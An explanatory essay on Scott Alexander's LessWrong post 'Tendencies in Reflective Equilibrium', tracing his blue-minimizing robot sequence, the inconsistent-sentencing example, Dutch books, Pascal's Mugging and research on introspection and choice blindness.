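# Scott Alexander's "Tendencies in Reflective Equilibrium": how reflection turns urges into values

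## Tendencies, urges and preferences

*Tendencies in reflective equilibrium* is a short essay about what people mean when they say they want something. Scott Alexander, an American essayist then writing under the name Yvain, published it in July 2011 on LessWrong, a group blog about human reasoning and its failures. Alexander argues that people have tendencies rather than ready-made preferences. A tendency is a disposition to respond in a certain way in a certain situation, whether or not any goal or belief lies behind the response. Someone who thinks about several tendencies together will find that some clash, and may give some up. Alexander writes that a tendency that survives this process is "about as close to a preference as you're going to get".

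"Preference" here means a stable ranking of outcomes that a person would act on, and would want to keep, across changes of situation. Much of what people ordinarily call a preference falls short of that, and Alexander had spent fifteen earlier posts explaining why. The LessWrong Wiki's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot (sequence)* lists all sixteen posts in order, ending with the essay on reflective equilibrium. Earlier posts cover topics such as how rewards shape the behaviour of animals and people, self-deception, introspection and neural networks. In the opening post, Alexander plans to start from behaviourism, an early theory that treats people as systems carrying out behaviour, look at the philosophers who doubt that goals and beliefs exist, and then ask why people feel as if they had goals and what to do about it. The closing essay addresses the last of these questions.

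### A robot that minimizes nothing

The opening post, *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, is a thought experiment. A robot carries a camera and a laser on a turret. Its program moves it forward a set distance, sweeps the camera around, and averages the red, green and blue values of the pixels. If the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at whatever looked blue, and drives on. Anyone watching would say its purpose is to eliminate blue. Perhaps a hospital uses it to destroy cancer cells stained with blue dye, or the US Department of Homeland Security built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms.

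In a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object, the robot ignores the projector and shoots at the hologram, to no effect, every time it visits. A machine trying to reduce the amount of blue would destroy the projector. If someone fits the robot's camera with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things register as blue, the robot doesn't try to stop them or correct for the lens afterwards, and it starts shooting yellow things.

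Alexander then adds a side module with human-level intelligence, which knows nothing of the robot's code and learns about itself only by watching what it does. The module can understand what holograms are, but the laser will still fire at them. If it had decided that it was on a quest against blue, its behavior with the lens on would leave it ashamed and baffled. In Alexander's story, it asks several thinkers known on LessWrong for advice, and they tell it that it secretly cares about status, or that several agents with different aims share its body, or that it needs to learn better strategy. Alexander grants that each explanation may be partly true, but he traces the mistake to the earlier step of calling the machine a blue-minimizing robot.

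Describing the goal more carefully does not rescue the idea that the robot has one. One could say that the robot minimizes whatever its present visual system registers as blue, except holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, because the description needs a new clause for each awkward case and predicts nothing about the next one. A reader proposed a more modest goal, that the robot prefers seeing blue and shooting to seeing blue and not shooting. Another pointed out that a blue-tinted mirror would make the robot shoot itself, which would end its shooting for good. Alexander replied that if the goal were to see as little blue as possible, the robot would fire only once, at its own camera, and then sit still. The only real goal in the story belongs to the designers, and it was lost when they turned it into code. The robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer." It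 runs its program without ever comparing possible futures and picking the action that leads to the best one.

Richard Kennaway, a reader who argued from control theory, objected that the blue-minimizing robot does have a goal. A room thermostat's goal is to hold the temperature near a set value, which it does by switching the heating on and off. On Kennaway's account, the robot holds the number of blue objects at zero in the same way. An object that the laser cannot destroy defeats the robot, much as a strong enough heat source overwhelms a thermostat, but neither failure shows that the device lacked a goal. Alexander answered with a second machine, Robot-1, whose goal really is to kill terrorists. Unlike the blue robot, which lets anyone reprogram it, Robot-1 would resist a hacker who tried to reprogram it to make cars, because the change would leave more terrorists alive.

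After some discussion, Alexander conceded that if a goal is whatever a control system holds steady, the robot has one, and that he should instead claim that its goals are not "context-independent and reflective". This does little to weaken the sequence's argument, which was always about the more demanding kind of goal that people credit themselves with and that a thermostat also lacks.

Readers asked whether the robot could represent human thought, since its intelligent module observes its behaviour but never controls it. Alexander replied that the robot was a metaphor for people, and that the sequence would treat their thoughts and words as by-products of the processes that determine behaviour. The closing essay gives thought a larger role. A person who notices a clash between two tendencies can edit one of them, which the robot's module cannot do.

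### The cookie and the astronaut

Attributing goals to something is useful because it helps predict what it will do. In the tenth post of the sequence, Alexander describes playing the strategy game Civilization IV against the computer. Nobody could work out the program's next move by tracing its code by hand, but a player who assumes it is trying to win can correctly predict that it will probably attack an undefended city on the border. People predict each other the same way. Alexander suspects that they also apply this method to themselves, and are then puzzled, like the robot, when their behaviour does not fit the goals they assumed.

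Alexander's test for whether the shortcut has gone wrong is to change the context and see whether the tendency persists. He takes it from a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who had remarked that the robot does not seem to steer the world towards any particular place "across changes of context".

An urge is a tendency that pulls on a person's behaviour whether or not they approve of it. Alexander's example is a cookie that tempts him while he is on a diet. He feels drawn to it, but no part of him has the goal of eating cookies. If the cookie were taken away, he would have no urge to press a red button that teleported one from the shop straight into his stomach. He would press a green button that deleted his urge to eat cookies without hesitation, even though he would then eat fewer of them. If somebody removed the cookie while he was distracted, he would not resent it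 later.

Little Timmy wants to be an astronaut. He would press a button that made him one, but he would avoid a button that removed the ambition, because then he would never go into space. If a distraction made him miss the application deadline, he would be angry afterwards. His ambition survives each change that removed the craving for the cookie. Alexander borrows terms from psychiatry to describe the difference, calling the ambition ego-syntonic (felt as one's own and approved of) and the craving ego-dystonic (felt as alien and unwelcome).

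The removal button provides stronger evidence here than anger does. As one reader objected, a machine built purely to maximize the number of paperclips would not be angry at a supernova for destroying some of its factories. Anger may be a signal to other people, and show only that a goal is consciously held. A person's answer to the button can also vary. Another reader described wanting to browse an entertaining website on the evening before a job interview, when the wish is a nuisance, and again after the interview, when browsing is a good way to unwind. The same person might press the button on one evening and refuse on the next. On this view, approval comes in degrees and depends on what else is at stake, so the test settles the clear cases but leaves many others undecided.

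Wanting to keep a tendency does not make it a full preference. Alexander says only that the conscious mind does "a little better" than the urges. Many people believe that helping others is the most important thing in life and would refuse a button that removed the belief. Yet it governs rather little of what they do, and they give away much less than half their income.

Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, doubted that a system's steering towards an outcome would settle what it wanted. Dai imagined replacing Alexander's robot with one that behaves identically but does pursue a goal. This robot models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells. It predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and it assigns a negative value to blue cells. The goal makes sense within the robot's model, but the real world is not a flat grid of coloured cells, so what does the robot "actually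 want"? One reader answered that it wants fewer blue cells according to its current model, and that this probably matches no coherent set of values over the real world. Another replied that the robot does not care about the question. Humans do care, and unlike the robot, they can reflect on the question when asked directly.

Dai's robot seriously weakens the idea that goal-seeking is the missing ingredient, because the robot has a goal in the full technical sense and its wants are still as doubtful as before. The reply seems right as far as it goes, and it shifts the search for human values from what people do automatically to what they would say on reflection.

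### From judgments to tendencies

*The limits of introspection*, the eleventh post, reviews experiments in which people gave mistaken reasons for their own behaviour. A reader asked whether any research showed how to get a more accurate picture of one's true preferences. Alexander answered that there are probably no true preferences to get a picture of. Someone who eats dinner at six every day can say "I prefer to eat dinner at 6" as a summary of the habit, but it would be false to add that a stable preference for six o'clock causes the behaviour each evening. Alexander said the best way to salvage preferences was to treat them as "tendencies in reflective equilibrium", and promised to explain later.

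In the fifteenth post, Alexander discusses why people who run from burning buildings may still decline cryonics (freezing the body after death in the hope of later revival). He thinks that a fire sets off fleeing, that the thought of old age sets off nothing in particular, and that people guess at their attitude to death afterwards. If a single attitude to death guided every decision, running from the fire would suggest that these people dread death and are betraying their real wishes by declining cryonics. But declining cryonics would equally suggest that they don't mind death much and have little reason to run.

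The term "reflective equilibrium" comes from moral philosophy. The legal scholar John Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, stresses that it is an invented technical term, which the philosopher John Rawls defined in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls took the idea from Nelson Goodman's work on induction, the practice of drawing general conclusions from observed cases. Goodman thought the search for a logical proof of induction was hopeless. In his view, people instead have to adjust rules of inference and particular inferences to fit each other, dropping a rule when it licenses an inference they cannot accept and an inference when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change.

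Rawls applied the same procedure to ethics. A person starts with judgments about right and wrong and looks for principles that would account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises one or the other, and reaches reflective equilibrium when the principles and judgments agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the mainstream view admits only "considered" judgments, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose by the answer. The philosopher David Lewis admitted opinions of every kind, expecting the process itself to weed out the bad ones.

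In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, the philosopher Carl Knight describes a narrow and a wide form of reflective equilibrium. In the narrow form, a person uses principles to tidy up the moral judgments they already hold. In the wide form, they also weigh rival moral theories, the arguments for and against those theories, and background theories about such things as human nature and society. This can lead them to reject a judgment that they would have kept under the narrow form.

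Alexander keeps the back-and-forth adjustment of reflective equilibrium but applies it to tendencies, rather than to judgments or intuitions as philosophers do. Unlike Rawls, he sets no conditions on what can be included, which puts him closer to Lewis. The result is also provisional, since Alexander speaks of equilibrium "in your current state" and doesn't claim that further thought would leave it unchanged.

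A reader of the closing essay asked what point Alexander meant to make with the new word "tendency", and suggested two possibilities, though Alexander seemed unlikely to endorse either. The first was that people should consult their behaviour as well as their intuitions when working out what they want, but Alexander had earlier refused to bargain with unconscious urges at all. The second was that whatever people still tend to do after reflection counts as their preference. The reader objected to this with the invented case of a man who slaps himself whenever he sees the colour red, decides on reflection that he should not, but cannot get rid of the reflex. Surely, the reader argued, this man does not prefer to be slapped. The only other explanation the reader could offer was that Alexander had been using "tendency" in recent posts and kept using it out of habit.

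Alexander replied that he had no particular agenda in choosing "tendency" over "intuition". If pressed, he would say that "intuition" implies a belief, such as that people who steal more deserve more punishment, while "tendency" implies an action, such as answering "five years" when asked to name a prison sentence. He was avoiding words that assume beliefs exist because he was unsure whether they do.

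This modest defence does not resolve the slapping case. The reflex is a tendency, and it outlasts reflection because the man goes on doing it. If it is not a preference, then what counts is whether he stands by the tendency after thinking about it. Alexander's own text fits that reading better, since he warns that a tendency in equilibrium "still won't automatically motivate you". The change of word also has a consequence that the reply does not mention. A contradiction between two judgments is itself a reason to revise one of them, but two actions can only differ. If Bob, the essay's main character, gives a longer sentence for a small theft than for a large one, he can keep both answers indefinitely unless he also has a tendency to care about being consistent.

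## From two prison sentences to an endorsed value

In *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, Alexander imagines asking Bob for a fair punishment for a homeless man who steals $1,000. Bob says ten years in prison. Later, after forgetting that question, he is asked about a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000, and says five years. He forgets both questions and gives the same answers when asked again, so they are not slips. Alexander then imagines showing Bob the two sentences side by side. Bob might say that poor people really do deserve heavier penalties. More likely, he says that he must have been prejudiced, and when he answers again he gives the larger theft the longer sentence.

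Alexander guesses that Bob arrives at the original numbers by imagining the crime, feeling bad to some degree, and picking a sentence that feels about equally bad. If a homeless thief calls up more vivid images of crime than a fund manager does, the sentence gets longer. It probably also gets longer if Bob is hungry. On this account, Bob never consults a rule that links thefts to punishments, and nothing makes his answers consistent until he remembers one while giving the other.

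Bob's hunger echoes a finding in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011). They found that Israeli parole judges ruled favourably in about 65% of cases at the start of a session, in almost none by the end, and in about 65% again after a food break. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) simulated an unbiased judge who avoids starting long cases just before a break. Because favourable rulings take longer, the simulation produced a similar curve.

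One could still write an equation that predicts Bob's sentences, perhaps from the amount stolen, the thief's wealth, how much Bob has eaten in the past six hours, and whether his local sports team has just won the pennant. Alexander is reluctant to call this equation a preference, because Bob would be horrified to see it and would choose brain surgery to get rid of it. Bob would not endorse it on reflection, just as the dieter would not endorse the craving for the cookie.

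But Bob might want to keep some of the terms. One reader pictured the homeless man pointing a gun at a cashier and the fund manager sitting at a spreadsheet, and thought violent crime was worse. If Bob had pictured the same thing, he could defend a term for violence no matter how much he reflected. Another reader suggested that $1,000 sounds like a lot next to a homeless man and $1,000,000 sounds like little next to a hedge fund, but Bob would probably disown a term based on that impression.

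Alexander therefore describes Bob as tending to give one answer in the $1,000 case and another in the $1,000,000 case, but also tending towards consistency, fairness and compassion. If Bob endorses equal treatment of rich and poor more strongly than his two answers, he can change the answers. He then has an endorsed value, one he stands by after reflection.

### Judging cases together

Alexander says that Bob's case is close to what researchers have observed, but he cites no study. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) report an experiment that resembles Bob's case in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*. They recruited 1,035 people eligible for jury service in Travis County, Texas, and asked them about punitive damages, the sums a court adds to compensation to punish a wrongdoer. Each participant read about one company's misconduct and judged how severely to punish it, then read about a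 second company, compared it with the first, and judged that one too. One case in each pair involved physical injury, such as a childproof safety cap that failed and put a child in hospital. The other involved financial loss, such as a firm that sold repainted cars as new.

The median award for an injury case, averaged over three such cases, was $1 million when participants judged the case on its own and $2.25 million when they compared it with a financial case. Awards in the financial cases did not change significantly. A third of the participants used a scale from 0 to 8 instead of dollars, and their ratings showed the same pattern.

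Sunstein and colleagues explain this by saying that people judge a thing against others of its kind. Most people call an eagle large and a cabin small because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. In the same way, they compare a fraud with other frauds and an injury with other injuries. They need to see both kinds of case together before they take into account that injuries are generally worse. People also have no shared rule for turning outrage into dollars or years. Even after deliberating, mock juries sometimes gave awards for the same case that differed by a factor of 100 or more.

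This supports Alexander's picture of someone who matches a punishment to a feeling and gives answers that look wrong side by side. But Bob's two crimes are both thefts, and Sunstein and colleagues expect people to be fairly coherent about crimes of the same kind, so their explanation applies to Bob only if he thinks of street theft and financial crime as different kinds of crime. The experiment also compared people who saw the injury case first with people who saw it second. Nobody had to revise an earlier answer, so the experiment shows that comparison changes judgments, but not that people react to their own inconsistency as Bob does.

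The same paper casts doubt on reflective equilibrium. If people construct their preferences on the spot, there may be no consistent system of moral intuitions for reflection to uncover. Alexander can accept this, since he thinks people make their values consistent by editing them. A bigger problem for him is the paper's claim that people easily keep neighbouring judgments consistent but seldom look for conflicts between distant ones. Any equilibrium Bob reaches will probably cover only the cases he happens to have compared.

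### Two ways to repair the sentences

If Bob decides that the larger theft deserves the longer sentence, he still has to choose the numbers. He can cut the homeless man's sentence from ten years to two, leaving the fund manager's at five, or raise the fund manager's to fifteen and leave the homeless man's at ten. He could also change both, to six years for the homeless man and eight for the fund manager. Alexander says only that Bob can come up with a "fair" sentence, which leaves open whether the homeless man spends two years in prison or ten. Bob's other tendencies may help him choose. Compassion is a reason for shorter sentences and a wish to deter fraud is a reason for longer ones, but together they may not lead him to one pair of numbers.

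In the Texas experiment, comparison raised the awards for injury but left the financial awards unchanged. This is poor evidence that raising the graver penalty is the right correction. Sunstein and colleagues attribute the uneven result to how people generally make comparisons: they see a bigger contrast when they compare the more prominent thing with the less prominent one than when they do the reverse. Whether people raise the graver penalty or lower the lighter one may therefore depend on how the question is asked.

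It may also depend on which case comes first. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which 1,023 people decided pairs of life-or-death legal cases in one order or the other. In the first study, a patient wanted to end his life in the hospital so that his organs could save two other people, and participants decided whether the court should allow it. Of the 98 participants who started with a patient who had multiple sclerosis, 61 said yes, compared with only 21 of the 101 who started with a patient who had depression.

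Across the studies, the order in which people saw a pair of cases changed their answers to one case but had little effect on their answers to the other. If people had simply wanted to be consistent, both answers would have shifted toward each other. In some pairs, the answer that shifted moved further from the one before it.

One reader of Alexander's essay had proposed a stricter standard, under which a person's judgments should agree with each other and with those of a copy who met the same cases in a different order. Troop and Lagnado's participants were mostly laypeople giving quick answers, and longer reflection might remove some of the order effect. If it didn't, a Bob who heard about the fund manager first and a Bob who heard about the homeless man first could settle on different sentences, each content with his own.

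### The Dutch book

The obvious reason to sentence consistently is fairness to the people going to prison. Alexander also considers the Dutch book argument, a more general argument for consistency that is popular with people who treat their beliefs as probabilities. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together guarantee a loss.

Suppose someone is 66% sure that a coin will land heads and 66% sure that it will land tails. They would value a ticket that pays $1 on heads at $0.66, and a ticket that pays $1 on tails at the same amount. They buy both for $1.32. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they lose $0.32 whichever way the coin lands. The loss equals the amount by which the two probabilities exceed 100%. If the probabilities added up to less than 100%, a bookmaker could profit by buying the tickets from this person instead of selling them.

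Alexander's own version uses two bets in which the inconsistent person stands to lose $2 or win $1. One bet is on heads and the other on tails, so this person always ends up a dollar poorer. (The last line of the example swaps "I" and "you" and hands the dollar to the wrong side.)

Alexander then points out that the trick works only on people who act on their stated probabilities. Someone can say that heads has a 66% chance and still refuse to risk $1.50 to win $1 on it, although by their own estimate the bet would gain them $0.15 on average. Alexander describes such a person as "literally too stupid to be tricked effectively", since nobody can take money from someone who refuses every bet.

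One reader objected that anyone who turns down such a bet either has a rule against gambling or doesn't really believe the 66%. Another answered that a mind can hold contradictory beliefs, and that a refusal shows only which of them is in control at that moment. A commenter tested this by offering an acquaintance $15 against $10 on a coin flip. The man declined. He declined again when the commenter changed the bet so that he would lose only if two flips both came up heads, saying he would feel bad whether he won or lost. He presumably knew the odds of a coin flip, so refusing a bet doesn't prove that someone lacks the belief.

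Even so, Alexander's reply proves less than it seems to. A person who refuses to bet loses no money but is still making the mistake the bets would expose, because they value the two tickets at $1.32 when the pair is certain to pay exactly $1. The reply does show that stating a probability and betting on it are separate tendencies. A Dutch book gives people a practical reason to be consistent only if they already tend to act on the probabilities they state.

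### Pascal's Mugging

Alexander's other reason for doubting consistency is a thought experiment called Pascal's Mugging. A stranger asks for $5 and threatens to take away a zillion units of utility (a measure of how good or bad an outcome is) if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but the usual way to weigh a risk is to multiply the size of the loss by its probability, and he can name any loss he likes. If the chance that he is telling the truth is one in 10<sup>24</sup> and he threatens a loss of 10<sup>30</sup> units, the expected loss is a million units, which makes paying the $5 look worthwhile.

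Most people feel they shouldn't pay. Alexander sees three beliefs in conflict: that the multiplication works, that he shouldn't pay, and that he should always be consistent. He thinks the last is the weakest.

Several readers thought he should have given up something else. One reply is that utility has an upper limit. If no possible loss matters more than a million times as much as $5, then a threat with less than a one-in-a-million chance of being true isn't worth $5, whatever number the stranger names. According to this reply, raising the limit doesn't make the mugger's offer worth taking, because there will always be likelier ways to secure an enormous benefit than paying an obvious fraud. Other readers argued that a being with such powers might just as easily punish people for paying, so the two possibilities cancel out. That works only if the two chances are almost exactly equal, since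 the same enormous number multiplies even a small difference between them.

Another reader argued that people who refuse to pay still care about consistency. They are betting that there is a better formula, not yet found, that is consistent and that they would endorse on reflection. This seems to be the best description of most refusers. They trust their verdict on the case more than they trust the current formula, and revising a principle to fit a firm judgment is an ordinary part of reflective equilibrium.

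Not everyone has the firm judgment. A reader described a friend who tried a friendlier version on a member of the public, promising that $50,000 would appear on his doorstep the next morning if he handed over $5 now. After five or ten minutes of conversation, the man came very close to giving up his last five dollars, which he needed to get home. He said afterwards the logic had made sense to him.

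Two readers also questioned Alexander's doubts about consistency. One asked why he would seek reflective equilibrium at all if he doesn't value consistency, and the other asked why any belief "has to give" if being inconsistent is allowed. They are right that the process can't start without some wish for consistency. But Alexander treats that wish as one tendency among many. It is strong enough that Bob would change a sentence rather than be unfair, but too weak to make Alexander pay the mugger, so he lives with the contradiction. He can't count that contradiction as resolved, though, because someone who still trusts the multiplication but keeps the $5 hasn't reached equilibrium on that question.

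### Staying in World A

Alexander met the same kind of clash again in 2022, when he reviewed *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten. The review discusses an argument known as the Repugnant Conclusion. World A contains 5 billion people whose happiness is 100, the highest possible, on a scale where 0 means not caring whether one lives or dies. World B adds another 5 billion people at 80, who take nothing from the first group, and this looks like an improvement. World C has 10 billion people at 95, which also looks like an improvement because it is fairer than World B and raises the average from 90. Repeating the two steps eventually leads to a trillion people at 0.01, whose lives are barely worth living.

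Alexander refuses to move to the last world. He would rather say that creating happy people is not especially praiseworthy. If a philosopher derived something terrible from that position, he would adopt other axioms, and if every set of axioms led to something terrible when extended to infinity, he would refuse to extend them. He would stay in World A and decline even the first switch, though he admits that this feels like passing up a benefit. This is like refusing the bets in the Dutch book, because he can't be led to the last world if he never leaves the first.

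Some readers took this as an attack on philosophy. In a follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replied that he was doing what philosophers usually do, testing which of his intuitions survive argument. He called himself "some kind of intuitionist". He was more certain that the final world was bad than that every step in the argument leading to it was sound, and he preferred to leave his rules vague until someone found better ones. This is close to the reader's bet on a better formula, and more careful than his 2011 suggestion that we might have to give up consistency.

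Alexander also revised a principle in the follow-up. In his review, he had proposed that creating people whose lives are good but below average is neutral or slightly bad. A reader pointed out that every real population has someone below the average, so a rule against having such children would end in extinction. Alexander replaced it with a simpler rule, that morality forbids creating people whose lives are worse than nothing but leaves open whether to create happy people.

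The same reader cited an impossibility theorem that makes the bet on a better formula look worse, at least for questions about population. As the reader summarized it, any consistent utilitarian theory must accept the Repugnant Conclusion or one of three other unwelcome results. One of the three is that it can be better to add a few people who suffer than a larger number whose lives are slightly good. So no consistent utilitarian formula avoids all four results. Someone looking for one can give up the intuition against one of the results, or do roughly what Alexander does and give up on ranking every possible population.

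### What an endorsed value can do

Alexander claims only a provisional equilibrium, so Bob's new sentences qualify as soon as he revises them, even if a third case or a conversation with a victim might later change his mind. One reader thought the focus on tendencies that have already settled was too narrow, because people also face one-off decisions and can sometimes foresee where their thinking will end up. On that view, which goes further than Alexander's wording, Bob may have valued heavier penalties for larger thefts all along, since anyone who knew him could have predicted his reaction to the two numbers.

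Alexander says that an endorsed value doesn't move people automatically, so they can motivate themselves towards it only "obliquely". This is easy to miss in Bob's case, because he only has to say a different number. The man who slaps himself whenever he sees red can't drop his reflex that easily.

Bob may be more like this man than he seems. Alexander's story stops while Bob still remembers being shown both answers. If he forgot once more, he might well give the homeless man ten years again, because the comparison may have corrected his answers without changing the feelings behind them. Sunstein and colleagues had a similar worry about judges. They thought experience with many kinds of cases would not be enough, and that courts would have to require judges to make explicit comparisons. Bob could adopt the same rule and compare the two cases before he passes sentence.

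## Where endorsement comes from and how it can mislead

In Alexander's account, a strongly endorsed tendency can overrule a weaker one, which is why Bob keeps fairness and gives up the two prison sentences he first proposed. Alexander suggests that people endorse consistency, fairness and compassion so strongly because doing so is socially useful. A police chief who jailed one thief, let another go because he was a friend, and admitted to not caring much about consistency would soon be out of a job. But a value's social usefulness doesn't obviously justify letting it overrule others.

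### Wanting, liking and approving

In an earlier post in the sequence, Alexander separates three ways of being in favour of something. Wanting is being moved to get it, liking is enjoying it, and approving is consciously endorsing it. Any of the three can occur without the others, which makes eight combinations, and he gives an example of each. A heroin addict wants heroin and likes it but may not approve of taking it. Alexander wanted to play disc golf every day and approved of it as exercise and time with his family, but while playing he felt only stress and anger at his missed shots. He approves of working in a soup kitchen without wanting to do it or expecting to enjoy it. (Some readers said that volunteering is more fun than it sounds.)

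When people say a goal is hard to reach, they usually mean something they approve of but don't want. Alexander explains the difficulty by treating approval as a weak reward. Thinking well of oneself is mildly pleasant, which is enough to control acts that take almost no effort, such as speaking or moving an arm. But studying Swahili is tiring, and approval is too weak a reward to outweigh the effort. Someone can therefore sincerely announce that they will start learning Swahili today and then never start.

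The announcement may still help. Once friends have heard it, the fear of looking stupid for giving up may succeed where approval failed. This is what Alexander means by motivating oneself obliquely. A dieter who leaves the sweets in the shop, or a shopper who freezes her credit cards in a block of ice, uses an easy act now to make a tempting one harder later. Announcing a plan doesn't always work, though. One reader had stopped telling people about plans to become a writer, believing that talking about it made them less likely to write, though a promise to write that same evening seemed safer.

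If Alexander is right, approval has the most control over what people say. Anyone who asks people about their values will therefore mostly learn what those people approve of, and may learn much less about what they want or would enjoy. The same applies to the machines he imagines, which act on preferences that people type in.

### How a desire comes to feel like one's own

Alexander explains why some desires feel alien using an idea from the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers, who proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. Liars often give themselves away, so it helps to believe one's own flattering story. On this view, the conscious mind holds mainly the beliefs and desires that other people will accept. An addict who takes heroin every day can't plausibly deny it, but if he experiences the desire as a compulsion from outside himself, he can truthfully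 tell his family that he wants to be clean. People admire astronauts, so an astronaut can experience the wish to fly in space as love.

In this account, willpower is a contest between desires in which the person identifies with the respectable side. An addict feels he has overcome his addiction if his fear of losing friends and money outweighs the pull of the drug, and feels his willpower has failed if it doesn't. This complicates the button test that Alexander applied to the cookie and the astronaut, because a person's willingness to delete a desire may partly depend on what other people think of it.

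### The dispute over taking the conscious side

Alexander had sided with the conscious mind two years before the sequence, in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009). The economist Bryan Caplan had argued that much talk about self-control is for show. Suppose a man loses his wife and children because he drinks, and he sincerely prefers alcohol to them. He will still say that he was a fool, because people pity a repentant drunk and are horrified by an unrepentant one. Alexander called this the Cynic's Theory. According to the rival Naive Theory, the man really wants to stop, but some unconscious force takes over his actions.

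Alexander argued that the two theories describe the same facts. In both, the conscious mind determines what the man says and the unconscious mind determines what he does. The theories differ only over which preference to call real. Alexander chose the conscious one, on the grounds that conscious minds can reason, take account of morality and have experiences.

Robin Hanson, another economist, asked why unconscious minds couldn't do the same, and recommended looking for a compromise between the conflicting parts of oneself. Alexander replied that he has obsessive-compulsive disorder and that his unconscious mind may insist he close a door eighty-two times. It also cares more about a photogenic American than a starving Ethiopian. Hanson objected that Alexander's conscious mind was judging each case, and that a comparison needs evidence about how both sides perform. A reader later gave an example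 in favor of the unconscious mind. Three days before an exam, the reader had planned to stay in and study, and had even locked up their Facebook password. They went out with a friend instead and still did very well in the exam. The reader thought such cases were much rarer than the reverse.

In 2011 Alexander tried a different argument, that people can't negotiate with their urges any more than with a tornado. They could offer a tornado fake villages to destroy in return for leaving real towns alone, but it can't understand a deal or keep one. Urges can't either, he says, and will go on following reward whatever the conscious mind has promised them. It may still be wise to give in to them a little, as a precaution rather than out of fairness, just as foresters allow small controlled fires to prevent large ones.

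This is a good argument against bargaining with an urge, but it doesn't show that people should give their urges no weight. A tornado gains nothing from flattening a village, but a person who overrules every urge may have a miserable life. A person can reach something like Hanson's compromise without a second party, by weighing what they enjoy against what they approve of.

Another reader argued that people's conscious ethics is a set of guesses about their own intuitive reactions. They notice the reactions, propose a principle, and revise it when a case like the Repugnant Conclusion feels wrong. If so, the unconscious mind often knows a person's ethics better than the conscious mind does. Alexander agreed that "conscious" and "unconscious" were poor terms and said he should have written about ego-syntonic and ego-dystonic desires. His later refusal to leave World A also fits the reader's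 description, since he trusted his intuition over an argument. So what a person endorses can't come from conscious reasoning alone.

### Invented reasons

People who reflect on their judgments usually ask why they made them, and they often get the answer wrong. *The limits of introspection* draws on a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people explain their behaviour by guessing at plausible causes. In one experiment, shoppers judged clothes laid out in a row. They chose the item on the far right four times as often as the one on the far left, whichever item was there, and gave reasons such as the quality of the fabric. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly all denied it.

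In another experiment, people who had memorized words such as "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide as their favourite detergent. After hearing how the experiment worked, only a third accepted that the words might have influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson also asked outsiders to predict which words would affect which answers. Their predictions were unrelated to the real effects but closely matched what the participants believed about themselves. The participants seem to have known no more about what caused their answers than a stranger would.

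The evidence from the first study on Alexander's list is weaker. Participants took electric shocks, and half of them first swallowed a placebo that they were told would cause palpitations and tremors. They tolerated shocks four times as strong as the control group did, presumably because they blamed the pill for the shocks' effects. Only three of the twelve people who took the placebo made that connection. A reader wondered whether the pill had affected only those three, in which case nobody's introspection had failed. The reader checked the original 1966 paper and found nothing about how participants explained their tolerance. The 1977 review had taken its claim about their explanations from unpublished data and gave no statistics. If the fourfold figure is an average and the other nine behaved like the control group, the three must have tolerated shocks thirteen times as strong. That seems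 unlikely, but the published work doesn't settle the question.

Later experiments on "choice blindness" provide better evidence. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 study by Petter Johansson and colleagues, who showed people pairs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the pictures before asking people to explain their choice, and participants gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

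Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried this with moral opinions. They recruited 160 people in a Swedish park and asked them to rate their agreement with twelve statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements on current issues, such as whether governments should be free to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The survey was on a clipboard with a hidden patch of glue. When participants turned back to the first page, a slip of paper had stuck to the glue, exposing statements that meant the opposite of the ones they had rated. Someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now appeared beside reversed statements.

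Participants missed just over half of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. Independent raters who didn't know the original answers judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. People noticed more often when their ratings were more extreme, but even when they had chosen the end of the scale, they missed almost a third of the reversals. Those who said they generally held strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice than the rest.

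Politeness probably doesn't explain this, because Hall and colleagues had made it easy for participants to say they had misread a question or marked the wrong box. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* later tested whether a tendency to yield to social demands explains the effect and, like earlier studies, found no support for this.

Alexander's process starts when someone notices that two of their tendencies clash. Most of the people in the park missed at least one clash between the page in front of them and an answer they had given minutes earlier. Many then gave good arguments for the reversed answer they had accepted. If people can argue sincerely for whichever view they believe they hold, a fluent defence is weak evidence that they have found their real values. But these were passers-by answering a survey, and nobody had asked them to think hard.

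### The order of the cases

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that professional philosophers, who think hard about moral cases, were as sensitive as two other groups to the order in which they saw the cases. The puzzles included the trolley problem. In one version, a person can save five people by flipping a switch that sends a runaway trolley towards one person instead. In another, they can save the five only by pushing someone off a footbridge into its path. People who saw the footbridge version first were more likely to judge the two acts equally bad, mainly because their verdict on the switch changed. Troop and Lagnado found similarly lopsided shifts with legal cases.

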